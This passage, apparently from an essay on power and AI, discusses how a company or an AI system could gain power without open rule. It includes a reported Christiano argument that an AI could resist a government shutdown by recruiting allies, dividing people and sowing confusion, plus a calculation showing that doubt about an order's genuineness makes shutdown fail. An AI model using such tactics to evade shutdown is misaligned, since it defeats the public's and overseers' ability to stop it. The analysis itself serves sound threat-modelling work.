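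A company could also gain power through offices that people already obey. Hadshar describes a future United States in which elections continue, but the parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by big technology companies. Voters reward whoever offers the most generous handouts, while a small group decides foreign policy behind the scenes. In this scenario, power moves even though citizens obey the same institutions as before and correctly expect each other to do so. The five-step argument leaves out this possibility.

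Open rule would be harder still for an AI system acting for itself, because few people would expect others to take its orders. It could work through a human leader whom people already followed, or control enough machines to manage without one. Or it might only need to stop people from acting together against it. In the lecture that Gibbs reports, Christiano said that such a system could recruit human allies, set people with conflicting goals against each other, and spread confusion when a government tried to shut it down. Ordinary people would not know whether to blame the AI or a government or company that was abusing it. Like Weingast's farmers and merchants, people who disagree about who has done wrong will have trouble uniting to stop it.

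Suppose ten companies run copies of a dangerous AI system, and an order to shut it down works only if all ten obey. If each has a 95 per cent chance of obeying, independently of the others, the shutdown succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. If doubts about whether the order is genuine reduce each company's chance to 80 per cent, it succeeds only about 11 per cent of the time. The system could therefore survive without anyone taking orders from it.
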